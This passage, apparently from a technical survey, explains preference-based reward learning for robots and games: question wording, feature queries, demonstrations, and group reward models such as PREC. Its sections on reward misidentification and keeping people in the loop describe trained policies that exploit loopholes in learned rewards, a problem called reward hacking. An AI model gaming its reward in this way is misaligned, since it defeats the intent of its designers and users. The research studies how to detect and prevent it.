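Instead of changing the model to suit people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer. They used the same kind of delivery game and aimed some groups at the usual model and others at regret. This table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended model significantly better than those of a control group:

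| What the researchers changed | People per group | Aimed at summed reward | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing people the numbers only tests the principle, because nobody knows the true reward in a real application. The easiest change is to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to add up rewards, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to think about regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

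The lessons on regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because they were tiring. People who took them reported more trouble concentrating than people who were taught to add up rewards. Even so, in the new game, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained to add up rewards fitted the usual model.

Most of the changes, including the new wording, also led to better learned rewards. The exception was teaching people to add up rewards in the game they were about to judge. Their answers fitted the usual model well, but policies trained on those answers did worse than the control group's. The researchers think this is because such answers cannot contain some of the information about the reward. When moves could have random results, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes led people to judge more by regret instead, so designers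 need to test new wording before using it.

The participants were small groups playing simple games whose scoring they had just learned. A passenger in an autonomous car hasn't been taught how to score its driving, and may find "better decision-making" hard to judge.

### Several reasons behind one answer

A comparison shows which behaviour a person prefers but not why. If a passenger chooses the smoother of two merges and it also leaves more room, the passenger may care mainly about smoothness or mainly about room, and the program may have to treat the two explanations as equally likely. Comparing a roomy but jerky merge with a smooth but close one would show which matters more, but the car may not be able to produce such a pair, or the recordings may not contain one.

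In 2018, Basu, Singhal and Dragan proposed a remedy called a feature query, which asks the person, after they choose a trajectory, which feature mattered most. If, for illustration, such answers are right 80 per cent of the time, one answer of "smoothness" from a passenger moves the odds from 50:50 to 80:20. In their tests, adding these questions yielded information faster than comparisons alone.

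Feature queries work only if the list includes a person's real reason and the person knows what it is. It is doubtful that people know their reasons when they judge driving, since about half the people in the simulator study did not recognise their own driving style. Freeform Preference Learning avoids a fixed list, but people take longer to judge each pair.

Demonstrations also give information about people's reasons. A person who demonstrates a merge has to balance room, speed and smoothness, so the recording shows how they trade these off. In 2019, Palan and colleagues used demonstrations to give the program a rough estimate of the reward, then comparisons to refine it.

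Ibarz and colleagues tested this combination on a larger scale. Their program first imitated recordings of an expert player and then improved through comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which would take about nine hours at the 750 an hour they assumed. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination did better than imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress.

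The program could also create comparisons from the demonstrations by treating any clip of the expert as better than an early clip of its own play. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore. In Breakout it made results worse, because the expert never used the best tactic, sending the ball through a tunnel and behind the wall. Demonstrations also held the policy back in Enduro, where the expert played worse than the trained policies.

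In most of these tests, a program compared the clips instead of a person, so the reason for each choice was known. The demonstrations helped largely by showing the policy parts of the game it would not have found by itself. The results are therefore strong evidence for combining demonstrations with comparisons, but only indirect evidence that demonstrations clear up ambiguity about people's reasons.

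### Right answers for the wrong reason

A reward model can predict nearly every answer and still have learned the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this on three simulated robot-arm tasks. For each one, they trained a reward model on 52,326 synthetic comparisons, far more than anyone would collect from people for a single task. They tested it on new comparisons of the same kind and then trained a policy on it:

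| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Suppose the spoon's position is measured in centimetres in front of the mouth. The true reward is highest at 0 and falls with distance in either direction, but a reward model could learn that smaller numbers are always better. Both rules rank 30, 10 and 0 centimetres in the same order. They differ at −20, which is 20 centimetres behind the mouth. That position is a failure under the true reward, but its learned reward is higher than the one for feeding the person. Reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward would therefore train the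 robot to move the spoon towards the back of the head.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the recordings, so the reward model rewarded speed, and the policy moved far faster than anything in the data. The reinforcement learning had worked as intended, since the learned reward was 45 for the spinning policy and only 3 for a policy that reached the target.

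Tien and colleagues then looked for what makes the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of each joint, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the reward model had used a relevant input incorrectly. A larger network did not reliably help either. Performance on the scratching task improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

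Missing information did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model had no information about the food, and success fell from 97 to 4 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information. The reward model therefore needs information about everything that people's judgements depend on, even if the policy doesn't.

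When judges wavered or skipped poor pairs, the policies were far worse than with a perfect judge. The reward model still predicted new comparisons at least as well, so checking its predictions would not have exposed the problem. Skipping poor pairs had been harmless or helpful in *B-Pref*, where new comparisons kept arriving during training. Here the program collected all its comparisons before training, so skipping may have left the reward model with too little information about bad behaviour.

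These experiments used only synthetic labels and simulated robots. But the failures did not depend on human error, so there is no reason to expect real people's answers to prevent them.

### Keeping people in the loop

The best-supported remedy is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful training runs, froze them and used each to train a new policy from scratch. Although starting with a good reward model should have made the task easier, the new policies did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They exploited loopholes in the reward model, a problem researchers call reward hacking, so the reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed.

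When comparisons continued during training, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind. As soon as the policy began to exploit a loophole, clips of that behavior appeared in the queries, and the judge could reject them. For example, the judge would reject a spinning arm the first time it was compared with an arm that reaches the target.

A program that learns from a fixed dataset can't be corrected this way. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies this case and compares it to a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. A player trained there may learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, because both behaviors fit the training data equally well. More varied data would help, such as recordings of the spoon behind the head as well as in front of it.

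Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour by penalising deviations from it. Performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well, though they think other forms of penalty may still work. Developers also can't judge safety from accuracy on held-out comparisons, since one reward model with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent. They have to train a policy and have people watch what it does.

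### When people disagree

The methods described so far treat all the answers as if they came from one person. Suppose that 60 per cent of passengers always choose a gentle merge and 40 per cent always choose a brisk one. A reward model fitted to all their answers gives the gentle merge a reward 0.4 higher, as it would for a single person with a slight preference for it. The policy trained on that model merges gently for everyone, including the 40 per cent who would always choose the brisk merge.

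A minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones, because people with strong preferences answer more consistently. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer brisk merges and choose them 60 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent feel sick during brisk merges and choose the gentle merge 98 per cent of the time. The gentle merge then gets 63 per cent of all answers. The result may be fair, but the designer didn't choose it, and the reward model doesn't record that there were two groups.

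Asking each person the same question twice can show whether people have different preferences or are choosing at random. If everyone chooses the gentle merge 60 per cent of the time at random, a person repeats their answer only 52 per cent of the time. If the split instead comes from people with firm but different preferences, nearly everyone repeats their answer. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses this idea for a benchmark in which people choose suitable robot actions from a list. It measures the quality of the answers by each person's consistency and does not count differences between people as errors.

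Disagreement between people may also undermine active learning, in which a program chooses which pairs to ask about. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes one such method, designed for a single annotator. The paper suggests that crowd-sourced answers may mix several distinct sets of preferences, which the algorithms it tested may struggle to capture. If so, a program that looks for pairs it is uncertain about may keep returning to those on which people disagree, and more answers won't resolve the disagreement. The paper leaves methods for several annotators to future work.

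### What personal and group models cost

One solution is to train a separate reward model for each person, but each model then learns only from that person's answers. If the model is small, answering takes little time. At four seconds each, the 100 training comparisons that each driver gave Katz's group would take about seven minutes. A deep network that needs 700 answers would take each user 47 minutes, and a fleet with 10,000 users would need 7 million answers.

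Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC, which learns a few reward models for groups of similar people. It first trains a network on everyone's unlabelled recordings to predict how the robot's state will change. This network supplies the features, so people's mistakes cannot affect them. The program then repeats two steps:

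1. It assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their answers.
2. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' answers, and also on everyone else's with 5 per cent of the weight, so that a small group does not depend on very few labels.

Finally, it trains one policy per group.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, whose tastes combined three qualities, such as stability and steady speed, in different proportions. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad rather than comparing them in pairs. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied users more than a single shared model or 30 separate ones did, both on average and among the least satisfied 30 per cent. These advantages mostly remained when the researchers altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

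Grouping users helps because it pools scarce labels. If thirty users give 50 labels each and are split into five equal groups, each group's reward model has 300 labels to learn from, whereas a personal model would have only 50. Each user would have to give six times as many labels for a personal model to have 300. With enough labels per person, personal models should do better, since each is fitted to one person's preferences rather than a compromise among several.

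Grouping patients also reduces the cost of safety checks. In the United States, a powered leg exoskeleton for medical use needs software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could plausibly do all this for five policies, but hardly for a separate policy for each patient.

The evidence for PREC is tentative because it comes from simulated users. Real people's preferences may depend on more than three qualities and may change from day to day. A new user also has to label some clips before the program can choose a group, and someone whose preferences fall between two groups gets a policy designed for other people.
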